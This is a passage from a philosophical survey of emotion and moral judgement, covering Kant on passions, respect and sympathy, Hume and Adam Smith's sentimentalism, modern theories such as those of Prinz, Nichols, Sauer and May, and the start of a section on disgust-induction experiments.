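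Kant's condemnation of the passions covers less than it seems to. Someone who is "passionate" about saving rainforests, but keeps her friends and does her duty, has no passion in Kant's sense. Formosa also contrasts the gambler with Bernard Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who weighs his family's claims and then leaves them for his art. Gauguin may be acting badly, but he chooses to leave, whereas the gambler loses his family even though he would choose them if asked.

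Part of Kant's case is true by definition, because he calls a feeling or desire an affect or a passion only if it leaves a person unable to reflect and choose. The rest is the factual claim that people do fall into such states, which fits of rage and overpowering addictions make hard to deny.

### What the duty of apathy demands

Kant argues that everyone has a duty of apathy, which is a duty to strive to be without affects and passions. A free person, he says, must govern herself by reason, and affects and passions are the feelings and inclinations that govern people in place of reason. The argument does not apply to ordinary feelings, which only prompt a person to consider doing something and leave her free to decline.

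In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant says natural inclinations are good in themselves and that wanting to root them out would be futile, harmful and blameworthy. For this reason, Formosa considers Kantian apathy closer to Aristotle's moderation of the passions than to the Stoic removal of them.

It is less clear whether apathy rules out harmless affects, such as jumping for joy. Formosa thinks it does not. In the same discussion, Kant warns against the "fantastically virtuous" person, who treats nothing as morally indifferent, not even the choice between meat and fish. But Kant's examples there concern food and drink, and Formosa, not Kant, extends the warning to joy. In the *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant endorses the Stoic principle that a wise person should never be in a state of affect, even out of compassion for a best friend. He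 adds that nature gave us compassion to guide us until reason is strong enough.

### Respect

Kant thought that reason must keep feeling in order, but also that one feeling, respect, comes from reason itself. In the early 1760s he was closer to his opponents and praised Francis Hutcheson, the Scots-Irish philosopher who held that people perceive right and wrong through a moral sense. By 1770 he had decided that moral concepts come from the pure understanding. This left him with a puzzle, which Ware (2014) describes in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*. Kant told his students that he could judge an action to be good and still be very far from doing it. Moral feeling is being moved to act by such a judgement. But he could not explain how a mere thought moves anyone, and he compared the answer to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists had sought in vain.

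In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, published three years after the *Groundwork*, Kant (1788) asks what awareness of the moral law must do to a being that also has inclinations, and no longer tries to explain how reason causes a feeling. He divides the self-regard in our inclinations into selfishness, which is excessive fondness for oneself, and self-conceit. Practical reason merely limits selfishness, so that people pursue their happiness within the bounds of the law, but it strikes down self-conceit altogether.

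Self-conceit in this sense goes beyond vanity, because a self-conceited person treats her own desires as if they had the authority of a law. Ware compares this with the way the moon looks larger near the horizon. Desires occur to us before moral thoughts do and keep recurring, so our own happiness seems more important than it is. Recognising this mistake is painful. Suppose the clerk with the envelope has been telling herself that years of poor pay entitle her to the cash. When she recognises that taking it would be wrong, she is disappointed to lose the money, and she also loses the idea that wanting it gave her a right to it. Kant calls the pain of this second loss humiliation.

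The same recognition also increases her respect for herself. The law that humbles her comes from her own reason, so recognising it shows her that she can act independently of what she wants. Kant gives the example of a man who is in the wrong and is the only one who knows it. Vanity, selfishness and dislike of the person he has injured make him reluctant to admit it, but he finds that he can set them aside and comes to respect himself for it. Respect therefore combines pain at the collapse of self-conceit with esteem for the law and for oneself as its source.

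Bernard Williams attributed to Kant the view that emotions are too capricious for morality, that people undergo them passively, and that natural causes determine who has them. Goy objects in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect* that this overlooks the feeling of respect. According to Kant, respect has the same object in everyone, and a person's own reason produces it.

### Whether respect moves the will

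Scholars disagree about whether this feeling helps motivate action. Andrews Reath, whom others class as an intellectualist, holds that recognising the law's authority is enough to produce action, and that the feeling is only the effect of this recognition on our inclinations. Affectivists such as Richard McCarty agree that recognition comes first but hold that a person also needs the feeling to act.

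Ware gives the example of a driver who wants to speed but slows down when he notices a police officer. The driver feels a pang of frustration only after he has decided to slow down, so the pang can't explain his decision. If respect is like this pang, the intellectualists are right that it doesn't explain why we act morally.

Kant's wording supports both sides. He writes that the moral incentive is "none other than the pure moral law itself", which suggests that the feeling adds nothing. He also writes that the law produces a feeling that helps it influence the will. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, argues that Kant would not have discussed respect at such length if it were a by-product. This is weak evidence, since Kant could have found a by-product worth discussing at length. Kolomý has much stronger evidence in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant says that every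 choice passes from the thought of an action to the deed through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. He makes no exception for actions done from duty, and says that in their case the feeling follows the thought of the law. On this evidence the affectivists have the stronger case, at least for Kant's later view.

Ware agrees that respect moves us but dislikes picturing it as one force pushing against others. He thinks Kant describes how things must appear to the person acting and leaves the underlying causes unknown. One objection is that hardly anyone can remember being humiliated by the moral law. Ware replies that Kant is working out what any being with reason and feeling must experience, not reporting what particular people say. That makes the theory hard to test, though Ware accepts that if Kant is right, some trace of the experience should turn up in ordinary life, as it does in confession.

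Both parties agree that the judgement comes before the feeling, so their dispute is about acting on moral judgements, not making them. Goy gives respect a larger role. She argues that it lets people sense the absolute worth of morality without formulating a judgement, which would explain how children and uneducated people can appreciate that worth. But Kant says in the second *Critique* that we do not use respect to appraise actions. Goy's proposal is compatible with this only if people sense through respect that morality matters and use reason to judge which actions are right.

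### The feeling without which people would be morally dead

The *Metaphysics of Morals* contains Kant's most emphatic statement that human beings need feeling. He lists four natural predispositions that make people receptive to duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of other human beings, and respect for oneself. Nobody can have a duty to acquire these, because someone who lacked them could not be put under any duty, including that one. Kant says that no human being lacks moral feeling entirely, and that a person who did would be "morally dead" and his humanity would dissolve into mere animality.

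Borges argues that Kant clearly thinks in the *Groundwork* and the second *Critique* that people can act morally without being moved by sensible feelings, but that he later becomes ambiguous. Kolomý thinks that nothing important changed. In his view, moral feeling and respect for oneself are both just respect under other names. He suggests that Kant lists the two separately to correct earlier writers who had treated self-esteem as the basis of duties to oneself. Kolomý admits that his reading has to treat some of Kant's wording as careless, such as a definition of moral feeling as pleasure or displeasure at one's own conduct.

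Kant says that we need moral feeling to become aware of the constraint contained in the thought of duty. The morally dead person, who lacks this feeling, might still work out that not everyone could make false promises, because nobody would then believe a promise, but he would not experience this as binding. He resembles the trainee who knows the handbook's rule about bribes, except that no explanation of the rule would help him. In the same passage Kant denies that we have a special sense for good and evil, any more than we have one for truth, so we cannot learn from moral feeling which actions are right.

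### Whether Kant wants people to cultivate sympathy

Kant's much later *Metaphysics of Morals* sounds very unlike the *Groundwork*. In it, he writes that we have a duty not to avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons and places where the poor lack basic necessities. In his view, we should seek out the poor to cultivate our natural compassion, and use this feeling as a means to active benevolence. He says compassion is one of the impulses nature gave us to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish.

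Some scholars deny that Kant asks anyone to feel anything. Kant distinguishes a passive sympathy, which spreads like warmth or an infectious disease and which nobody has a duty to feel, from a free kind that rests on practical reason. Rudolf Makkreel argues that the free kind is not sympathy. Melissa Seymour Fahmy translates the key phrase as describing a duty to communicate with one another about our feelings, and she reads the duty to cultivate compassion as a duty to try. Both can cite Kant's statement that nobody can love at will.

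Vilhauer answers that we control our feelings indirectly, through imagination. According to Kant's lectures, putting oneself in another person's place is a skill that improves with practice. A person can decide to use this skill, and sympathetic feelings follow without a further decision. Vilhauer also cites lecture notes in which Kant equates the disputed German word with sympathy. These are students' notes, some taken twenty years before the *Metaphysics of Morals*, so they count for less than the published text, but they show that Kant had the idea of sympathy directed by reason.

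If Kant wants people to cultivate sympathy, he needs a reason that fits his theory of duty. Perhaps sympathy is a reserve motive for when duty fails to move us. Marcia Baron objects that anyone who looks for such help is already treating duty as less than fully compelling. It would be like calling an action obligatory and then asking for other reasons to do it. Paytas thinks this is too harsh on people who know their own weakness and prepare for it. He objects instead that a reserve motive becomes less valuable the better a person is, whereas most people would want even a saint to have sympathy.

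Others, including Nancy Sherman, hold that sympathy shows us who needs help and when. A writer who isn't bothered by bad reviews may learn through sympathy that a colleague is badly hurt by one. Paytas replies that we can feel sorry for the colleague only after noticing that she is upset. He is probably right that sympathy isn't a form of perception, but people prone to it may pay closer attention to others.

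Paytas's own proposal is that we have a duty to cultivate sympathy because the people we help need it. Suppose a woman has lost her husband in an accident, and a neighbour brings her a warm meal purely from duty. She may well be grateful. But if everyone who came to her door felt nothing, she would remain alone with her grief, and even "an entire army of cold philanthropists" could not comfort her. Kant's *Groundwork* partly supports this proposal. When Kant argues that nobody could consistently want a world where people refuse to help one another, he mentions our need for other people's love and sympathy, not for their money. But he does not say that the duty to cultivate sympathy is based on this need, so Paytas has to supply that step.

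Vilhauer gives sympathy an even more central role. We have a duty to adopt other people's permissible aims, such as a friend's aim of learning the cello. Morally, this aim is only permissible, and its value comes from the friend having chosen it. Vilhauer argues that to adopt the aim as the friend sees it, we have to imagine her point of view and feel some of the aim's appeal.

The best evidence on the other side is Kant's praise for the Stoic sage, who does everything he can to rescue a friend and, when he fails, asks why it should matter to him. Kant adds that there can't be a duty to increase the suffering in the world by sharing it. Vilhauer replies that even a sage ought to suffer with a friend he can't help, since otherwise he has not adopted the friend's aims. This may be a better position than the one Kant took. On balance Kant does want people to cultivate sympathy, but he calls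 this an indirect duty and describes the feeling as a means. That fits the view that sympathy is a useful instrument better than the view that it has equal standing with respect.

### Rational beings without inclinations

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that pure practical reason causes respect for the moral law, but that respect also requires the sensible feeling that underlies our inclinations. As Goy notes, he concludes that respect cannot be attributed to a supreme being, or to any being without sensibility. Such a being would have no self-love for the law to limit and no self-conceit for it to strike down, so it would feel no humiliation, and no rise in esteem as the humiliation passed. The law would also not be a command for it, because nothing in it would oppose the law.

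A human without moral feeling would be morally dead, because he would have nothing to set against his inclinations. A god or an angel could lack the feeling without harm, since it has no inclinations to oppose. Kant's claim that we need moral feeling therefore applies to creatures like us, and later arguments about whether machines could be moral depend partly on whether machines are more like humans or angels in this respect.

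A being without feelings might still have trouble helping humans. Formosa points out that without feelings and inclinations we could not form a conception of happiness, because we would have no material for one. On Vilhauer's account, sympathy also has to draw on one's own experiences. If they are right, a purely rational being could know that it ought to promote people's happiness but have only a secondhand idea of what happiness is.

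### How far Kant holds either claim

Kant comes close to saying in two passages that emotion always distorts moral judgement. In the *Groundwork*, he says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations. In the second *Critique*, he says that even tender sympathy confuses the considered maxims of right-thinking people. Formosa suspects that Kant gave up the first view once he had distinguished passions from other inclinations. The second claim applies only when the sympathy arises before any thought of duty and determines what the person does.

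Kant therefore holds the weak form of the distortion claim. He thinks feeling misleads when it prevents comparison with other feelings, when it has hardened into a passion, or when it decides the matter before a person has considered her duty. Popular accounts in which he claims that emotion "always" clouds moral reasoning omit respect, a feeling that he thinks weakens an illusion. They also omit his view that people can misjudge even when calm, because self-conceit inclines everyone to overrate their own claims.

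Kant rejects the idea that reaching a moral verdict requires emotion. Reason supplies the standard, and a being with no feelings could apply it. He accepts, at least in his later work, that human beings need a feeling in order to act on their verdicts and even to be aware that those verdicts bind them. He is less committed to the idea that people learn right from wrong through emotion. When he says that compassion holds the reins until reason is strong enough, he is explaining how people behave well until then, not where their concept of duty comes from. Hume had argued half a century earlier that reason could not reach a moral verdict by itself.

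## How feeling could produce a moral verdict, from Hume to the present

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume asks whether people tell virtue from vice by comparing ideas, as they do in geometry, or through an impression, a term he uses for both feelings and sensations. His opponents, among them the English clergyman Samuel Clarke, thought people did it by comparing ideas. Clarke held that some actions fit their circumstances and others don't, and that every rational being, including God, can see which. Hume thought this must be wrong, because moral verdicts move people to act and comparisons of ideas do not.

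### The argument from motivation

Hume's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral judgements by themselves influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people feel or do.
3. Therefore moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

Hume appeals to common experience to support the claim that moral judgements move us. People avoid some acts because they think them unjust, and do others because they think they are obliged to. Teaching moral rules would be pointless if the rules made no difference to what people did.

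Hume has two arguments that reason alone moves nobody to act. One is that reason discovers what is true or false, and a passion is neither, because it doesn't represent anything. This depends on a theory of emotion that many philosophers now reject. If Nussbaum is right that anger contains the belief that someone has done a wrong, then anger can be false and reasoning can remove it, as it removed her anger at the flight attendants. The other argument is that all reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or works out causes and effects. A man can learn by reasoning that a fruit is sweet and that a ladder would reach it, but he will fetch the ladder only if he wants something sweet. Hume adds that mistakes in such reasoning are not vices, and that a man who takes a nasty fruit for a delicious one, and then tries to get it in the wrong way, deserves pity more than blame.

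Rationalists have attacked every step of Hume's argument. Some deny that moral judgements must motivate the people who make them. A deeply depressed man may think that he ought to visit his sick mother and feel no motivation to go. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, suggests that Hume was probably describing how people generally behave, not stating a necessary truth, in which case a few exceptions would do his argument little harm. But rationalists can explain a general tendency more easily than a necessary truth. Perhaps people usually act on their moral judgements because they usually want to do what is right. That desire would then motivate them, and the judgement could still come from reason.

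Kantians reject the premise that reason is inert. They believe that practical reasoning can settle what to aim at, and they complain that Hume leaves it off his list of kinds of reasoning without argument. Kauppinen thinks they need to show that this process counts as reasoning and that it yields definite conclusions about ends. John McDowell, who draws on Aristotle, argues that a virtuous person's view of her situation can be enough to make her act, without a separate desire. If a friend is in trouble, the trouble stands out for her, and she loses sight of the attractions of an evening at home. One might object that somebody else could see everything she sees and still stay home. McDowell answers that such a person doesn't really share her view, but it is hard to think of an observation that could prove him wrong.

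One can also accept both premises and deny that the conclusion follows. Even if the process of reasoning moves nobody, it might produce a state, the judgement, that does. Hume rules this out by saying that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive". As Kauppinen notes, he doesn't defend this assumption, and he also allows that reasoning can excite a passion by showing someone that a suitable object for it exists. A rationalist can say the same about wrongness. Reasoning shows the clerk that taking the bribe is wrong, and the thought then repels her. Hume would have to answer that it repels her only because she already cares about fairness or about the people in the queue. He may be right, but that would show only that people need emotion to act on a verdict, not to make one.

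### Looking for the wrongness in a murder

Hume also argues that reason could not detect wrongness even if nobody ever had to act on a moral judgement. If wrongness were a relation between things, it would be present wherever that relation held. An acorn falls from an oak, and the sapling grows until it overtops and kills the parent tree. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relation to the victim, since both kill what gave them life, yet nobody blames the sapling. To the objection that the sapling didn't choose to kill, Hume answers that the choice only causes the killing and doesn't change the relations.

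This answer is weak. A murderer knows whom he is killing and means to do it, and no tree stands in that relation to anything. People's verdicts depend heavily on what the person knew and intended. According to May, people are much less likely to condemn a woman who puts poison in a colleague's coffee if she thought it was sugar.

A later example in the same part of the *Treatise* is better because it includes the murderer's state of mind. Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact called vice. He says the reader will find motives, passions, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until they look within themselves and find a feeling of disapproval. When you call an action vicious, Hume writes, "you mean nothing, but that from the constitution of your nature" you feel blame when you contemplate it.

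If Hume meant this literally, people could hardly ever disagree about morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ann, who says eating people is wrong, and Beth, a committed cannibal, who says it isn't. If each is only reporting her own feelings, both are telling the truth and they have nothing to argue about. A rationalist can also object that the murder passage assumes what Hume has to prove. On the rationalist's view, reason grasps that killing an innocent person is wrong by considering the motives and intentions Hume lists, and there is nothing further to look for. Kauppinen thinks Hume is best read as holding a subtler view, on which a moral judgement is a belief about how a person's character would make us feel from a point of view that everyone can share.

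### Sympathy and the general point of view

Hume's account of how the feeling arises begins with sympathy, by which he means a tendency to take on other people's feelings, which we would now call empathy, rather than concern for them. A person notices the outward signs or the causes of someone else's feeling and forms an idea of it, which becomes so lively that it turns into the feeling itself. Hume says that watching the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons for a surgical operation would terrify him before it had even begun.

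Sympathy then leads to approval. Some traits, such as generosity, reliably please the people around whoever has them. When we think about such a trait, we pick up their pleasure, so the trait pleases us too, in a special way that Hume identifies with moral approval. Disapproval works similarly. An onlooker who thinks about the builder's dishonesty picks up the frustration of the people the builder tried to push past, and so comes to dislike the trait.

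Hume saw two difficulties with basing moral judgement on shared feeling. The first is that we share the feelings of people close to us far more easily than those of strangers, but we don't judge strangers less virtuous for that reason. A diligent servant of ours may inspire more affection than Brutus does in a history book, but we don't conclude that the servant is the better man. The second is what Hume calls virtue in rags. A generous man in prison can't do anybody any good, so there is no pleasure for us to share, but we think as well of him as if he were free.

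Hume's solution is that we correct our feelings. We set aside our own interests and our relation to the person we are judging, and imagine how his character would affect those who usually deal with him. We also consider the effects a trait tends to have, not those it happened to have. Hume thinks we do this because people who judged only from their own position would continually contradict one another, and would contradict themselves whenever their circumstances changed. He doesn't think we are trying to match a standard outside human feeling. He admits that our feelings don't always change when we try to correct them, and says that we then correct our language instead.

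Adam Smith, Hume's friend, gave a different account in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). For Smith, we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's situation, so we may feel something that she does not. For example, we feel distress for a man who has lost his reason, even if he laughs and sings. We approve of someone's feeling when we find that we would feel much the same in her place, and noticing this agreement is pleasant. We judge that someone deserves punishment when we share the resentment of the people he has hurt and do not sympathise with his motives.

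Smith's remedy for bias is an imagined judge. Children, who want other people's approval, learn to see their own conduct as others see it. But other people are often biased or don't know our real motives, and self-love makes us misjudge ourselves. So adults learn to ask how an impartial and fully informed spectator would respond. This spectator still feels resentment at injuries and gratitude for kindness, but only as much as someone with no stake in the matter would.

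Both men therefore agreed with Plato and Kant that raw feeling misleads people, but they wanted people to feel from a more impartial point of view, not to judge without feeling. A rationalist will object that stepping back from one's own interests is itself a form of reasoning. David Enoch makes a sharper objection. It makes sense to prefer an impartial person's reactions if there is an independent moral truth that he is more likely to detect, but a sentimentalist denies that there is one. Hume would reply on practical grounds that people who stick to their uncorrected reactions can't talk to one another or live together.

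This gives people a reason to correct their feelings, but they may not correct them far enough. If nearly everyone in a town despises the same minority, the townspeople won't contradict one another much. Hume can say that the minority's suffering counts from the general point of view, but people first have to feel it. Sophie de Grouchy wrote in 1798 that sympathy relies on memories of one's own pain, and that the privileged, spared "the school of pain and adversity", would be short of compassion.

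### Four modern theories

Prinz combines Hume's view with his own theory that emotions are perceptions of bodily change. He uses "sentiment" to mean a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions. For example, someone with a sentiment against stealing tends to feel angry when others steal and guilty if she steals herself. When she hears of a theft, the sentiment produces anger, and this anger is her judgement that the theft was wrong. The anger represents the theft as the sort of thing she disapproves of and makes her want to punish the thief. Prinz can therefore explain how a judgement can be both true and motivating.

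The drawback of Prinz's theory is relativism. It holds that an act is wrong if some observer has a sentiment against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that almost any act has both critics and admirers, so the same act would be both right and wrong. A relativist can avoid this by speaking only of what is wrong for a particular person or group. But then slavery would become right for any society that came to approve of it, whereas most people would say that the society had become worse.

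Shaun Nichols gives feeling a less direct role. He thinks moral judgement needs both rules and feelings that back some of them. Many rules forbid things that bother nobody in themselves, such as wearing a hat indoors, while others forbid things that would upset us even without a rule, such as hitting someone. Nichols thinks feeling explains why people treat the rule about hats as a convention and the rule against hitting as moral. They think the authorities could change the convention, but that hitting would be wrong whatever the authorities said. He also suggests that rules backed by feelings are more likely to survive from one generation to the next, which would explain why so many societies have rules against hurting people.

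In one of Nichols's own studies, people treated a dinner guest's snorting and spitting into his napkin as somewhat more like a moral wrong than an ordinary breach of manners. May points out that such a guest could also seem to do more harm to the other diners, so a belief about harm could explain the result. He also doubts that the moral/conventional distinction is a good test of whether someone is making a moral judgement. Heidi Maibom gives the example of a meeting where only the person holding a stick may talk. The rule depends entirely on whoever is in charge, but many people would think it wrong to break it while it is in force.

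Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that to think something shameful is to think that shame is a fitting response to it. They deny that an evaluation is a feeling, because someone may be ashamed of her accent while believing that it isn't shameful. Allan Gibbard had already given this kind of account of wrongness. On his theory, to think stealing wrong is to think that it makes sense for a thief to feel guilty and for others to resent him. D'Arms and Jacobson are more interested in other values. As Olson explains in a review of their book *Rational Sentimentalism*, they complain that philosophers have neglected the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome in favour of the moral.

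"Fitting" has a narrow meaning here. Amusement at a funny joke can be fitting even if laughing would be cruel, and a bribe to feel guilty would not make guilt fitting. Explaining wrongness in terms of fitting guilt risks circularity, because the natural explanation of why guilt is fitting is that the person has done something wrong. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to human responses. Fear looks like the easiest case for such a challenge. If fear is fitting exactly when something is likely to do harm, one could identify what is fearsome without mentioning fear.

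Hanno Sauer, whose work is close to Prinz's, tries to give reason a larger role. He calls moral judgements educated intuitions. In his definition, a person makes a moral judgement when her disposition to approve or disapprove of an action causes her judgement in a way she could endorse on reflection if she were fully informed and rational. This separates moral judgement from mere dislike. A man who can't stand his neighbour's voice would not, on reflection, treat his irritation as a reason to condemn her.

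Eggers finds Sauer's definition of moral judgement unstable. If it means the reaction a perfectly informed and rational version of someone would have, then nobody has ever made a moral judgement. In other passages Sauer seems to mean people's actual reactions, provided that they hold up under later reflection. But then a clerk who condemns a bribe for the first time can't know whether she is making a moral judgement until she has reflected on it later.

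### The tired judge

Suppose that the builder who tried to bribe the clerk ends up in court at the end of a long day. The judge reads the file and concludes that what he did was wrong as well as illegal. She is exhausted and feels nothing about him. Most people would say that she has made a moral judgement, so anyone defending a theory that denies it must give a good reason.

Nichols can easily accept this, because the judge is applying a rule that feeling backs, and he doesn't think she has to have the feeling each time. Smith similarly thought that people make most of their moral judgements by general rules drawn from their emotional responses to particular cases. Hume can say that she has corrected her language without correcting her feelings. On Gibbard's theory, she believes that resentment of the builder makes sense, which she can do without feeling any. Sauer's definition also covers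 her verdict, as long as her standing disapproval of bribery led her to it.

The case is harder for Prinz to explain. If the judgement is the anger itself, then without anger the judge has not made one, and is only repeating what she would say on a better day. That is hard to believe if she gives the same reasons and would defend them just as firmly in the morning. Prinz sometimes says instead that judging something wrong is having an emotional attitude towards it, and the judge does have a lasting disposition to be angry about bribes. But she has this disposition even when she is asleep, so it can't be the same thing as the conclusion she reached about this builder at ten to six.

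The judge is a counterexample only to the view that every verdict needs a feeling at the time it is made. A judge who had never felt anger, guilt or resentment would be a much harder test. On Nichols's theory, she could learn the rule against bribery but would treat it as a convention. It is less clear what Gibbard should say about her. She might learn from other people when resentment makes sense, much as a colour-blind person learns that tomatoes are red, and then get nearly every case right, but she might still not understand what she was saying.

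### From necessary and sufficient to "consists of"

Prinz and Sauer don't rest their case on intuitions about judges. They argue from experiments and clinical studies, and Eggers sets out their argument as follows:

1. Emotions are necessary for moral judgement.
2. Emotions are sufficient for moral judgement.
3. If emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, then moral judgements consist of emotions.
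4. Therefore moral judgements consist of emotions.

The evidence that emotion is necessary for moral judgement comes from psychopaths and people with brain damage. The evidence that it is sufficient comes mostly from experiments in which researchers made people disgusted or angry and then asked for their verdicts. Eggers disputes the evidence for both premises and argues that the conclusion would not follow even if they were true.

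Emotion could be sufficient for moral judgement in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, nobody could be in the relevant emotional state without making a moral judgement. Eggers finds that Prinz and Sauer end up defending only the much weaker claim that emotions can alter moral judgements in combination with other causes. In this weak sense, petrol is both necessary and sufficient for a car's speed, since the car won't move without it and goes faster with more of it, but speed does not consist of petrol. Even if emotion were necessary and sufficient in the strong sense, it would not strictly follow that moral judgements consist of emotions, because two things can always occur together and still be different. It would, however, be a reasonable guess.

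Prinz offers the conclusion as the best explanation of the evidence, not as a deduction from it. Eggers has several objections to this too. If an emotion causes a judgement, the judgement is something other than that emotion. It might be another emotion, but it might equally be a belief, since emotions often change beliefs. For example, fear makes people overestimate the chance of a plane crash, but this doesn't show that estimates of probability consist of fear.

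The two bodies of evidence also concern different emotions. Researchers usually trace psychopaths' trouble with moral judgement to a lack of empathy and compassion, whereas the experiments on ordinary people induce disgust, anger or happiness. To connect the two, one would have to say that moral judgements consist of compassion and that disgust and anger alter it in some regular way. Nobody has shown this, and Prinz, who wrote an article called *Against Empathy*, would not accept it. The experimental results also differ among themselves. In Prinz's own studies, disgust made people harsher about crimes against nature, and anger made them harsher about crimes against persons. If these results show what moral judgements consist of, some judgements seem to consist of disgust and others of anger, and it is unclear why both should count as the same kind of thing.

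Eggers himself thinks moral judgements are beliefs about which desires a person would be justified in putting before others. He counts this as rationalism. Other philosophers would call this type of theory neo-sentimentalism, D'Arms and Jacobson's label for the idea that evaluating something means judging an emotion appropriate. Here the two sides disagree mainly about the name. Both accept that the tired judge believes something and need not feel anything, and that her belief concerns how people could rightly respond.

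### May's unconscious reasoning and Kauppinen's reply

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) argues that rationalists can explain moral judgement without appealing to emotion, because people can reason without noticing. For example, an employee may find herself convinced that she is about to lose her job without being aware of the reasoning behind her conclusion. May argues that moral judgement usually works the same way. People rapidly work out how much harm an action did and how involved the person was in causing it, and reach a verdict on that basis.

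His evidence comes from studies that change one detail of a story and compare the verdicts. People judge killing an enemy more harshly than letting him die, and intended harm more harshly than accidental harm. Many can't say which principle they are following, just as native speakers usually can't state the rules of their grammar.

May then presents sentimentalists with a dilemma. Suppose a video about refugees fills someone with compassion, and she realises that her country ought to take them in. If her compassion includes thoughts about their suffering, those thoughts can account for her judgement, as they can when someone is angry about a stolen wallet. If it is a bare feeling, it can help only by directing her attention to facts from which she then draws a conclusion. Surprise at a mathematical result can direct attention in the same way, yet we don't take mathematics to be based on surprise.

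In *What Is Sentimentalism?*, Kauppinen accepts that May has refuted some exaggerated claims about the power of emotion, especially emotions unrelated to the act being judged, but argues that most philosophical sentimentalists never made those claims. Smith thought that people usually apply general rules, and that emotion explains how they first came to find certain kinds of act wrong. Evidence that a bad smell barely changes an adult's verdicts doesn't test that explanation.

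Kauppinen also thinks that May uses "reasoning" too loosely. A person who reasons bases a conclusion on premises she believes. May suggests that people infer that an object is furniture from their belief that it resembles sofas and tables. Kauppinen replies that they would already need to be able to recognise furniture to notice the resemblance. People's verdicts may fit a principle even if nobody inferred them from it. In another reply to May, Rottman (2019) argues that quick, unemotional intuitions can come from evolution or from growing up in a particular culture. If so, a verdict that didn't come from emotion need not have come from reason.

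Kauppinen's most important objection is that the studies show people reasoning about intentions and consequences, but don't show that reasoning alone takes them from there to a moral conclusion. Hume agreed that "much reasoning should precede" a moral feeling. Kauppinen gives the example of inferring that Clinton did something wrong because he lied and lying is wrong. This is reasoning, but it doesn't explain where the belief that lying is wrong comes from. That belief might come from a more general principle, but then belief in that principle would need explaining too. Some rationalists say that such a belief is self-evident to anyone who understands it. Some sentimentalists say that people generalise from the resentment they feel at particular lies. May says that rationalists could do without foundations and make their moral beliefs as coherent as possible, or could accept basic moral beliefs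 and deny that these need backing from emotion. Both positions are possible, but the experiments don't support either of them over the sentimentalist's answer.

Kauppinen argues that emotion is the better answer. Evolution has probably given social animals a tendency to react badly to cheats, to those who take favours without returning them and to those who grab more than their share, and other primates react similarly. People also widely consider these things wrong. Sentimentalists can explain this overlap by saying that the reactions came first and moral judgement grew out of them. Kauppinen says that on the rationalist view, it is a coincidence that reason condemns just what already made us angry.

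"Coincidence" is too strong. Cheating harms people who rely on one another, so evolved anger and careful reasoning could both pick it out for that reason. The parallel is also incomplete. Evolution has presumably also disposed us to favour our relatives and distrust outsiders, and many people condemn both in a judge, for example. Kauppinen can answer, with Hume, that these are the reactions we have had to correct. But a rationalist would expect reason to make the same corrections, so the parallel gives sentimentalism some support, but less than Kauppinen claims.

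Kauppinen describes a version of sentimentalism on which emotions explain why certain moral rules spread, and people then learn the rules from one another. This version is the safest from May's evidence, and it also implies the least about any one person. On this view, someone who never responded emotionally to anything could have learned all her verdicts from people who did.

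## Whether inducing disgust or anger changes moral verdicts

Haidt's view is bolder than Kauppinen's and easier to test. In his 2001 social intuitionist model, a moral judgement usually starts with an intuition, a quick and automatic sense that something is right or wrong. Haidt counts moral emotions among these intuitions. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, cite his example of a person who feels a flash of revulsion at the thought of incest and knows at once that something is wrong. If she reasons at all, she does so afterwards, to defend her verdict.

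Part of Haidt's evidence is moral dumbfounding. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked people about acts that break a taboo but seem to hurt nobody, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People tended to treat these acts as moral wrongs rather than breaches of convention. May reports that they often kept condemning such acts even when they could not find a reason that satisfied them.

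May replies that people who can't state their reasons may still have reasoned unconsciously. He also cites work by Daniel Jacobson and by Edward Royzman and colleagues that questions whether people believe the acts are harmless. Someone who reads that a brother and sister kissed passionately and came to no harm may still think the pair took a terrible risk, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. That risk is a reason for her verdict, even though the experimenter has told her not to count it. Dumbfounding shows that people can't always explain their verdicts, which leaves open whether emotion produced them. To show that it did, an experimenter has to change the emotion and leave everything else alone.

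### Why experimenters chose disgust

Suppose the judge who hears the builder's case sits in a courtroom that smells of drains. The smell has nothing to do with bribery, but if her verdict depends on how she feels, it may make her harsher. The usual explanation, which *Scents of right and wrong* sets out, is that people sometimes mistake the source of a feeling, especially when they haven't noticed where it came from. The judge would mistake her disgust at the drains for disgust at the bribe.

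If the smell did change her verdict, both Hume's followers and his opponents could cite the result as evidence. It would suggest that feeling helps to produce moral judgements, but also that it distorts them, since the smell of drains is irrelevant to judging bribery.

Landy and Goodwin consider disgust a cleaner test than anger of what feeling does by itself, because people can feel disgust without blaming anyone, as they do at rotting meat. An experimenter can't easily separate anger from the belief that someone has done wrong, as in the example of the stolen wallet.

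Some researchers separate three claims about disgust. The first is that moral wrongs disgust people, which a rationalist can accept because the disgust may follow the verdict. The second is that disgust makes people condemn wrongs more harshly, and most of the experiments test this claim. The third and strongest is that disgust makes people condemn acts they would otherwise think innocent, which comes closest to the view that emotion is sufficient for a moral judgement.

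### Hypnosis, smells, bitter drinks and noise

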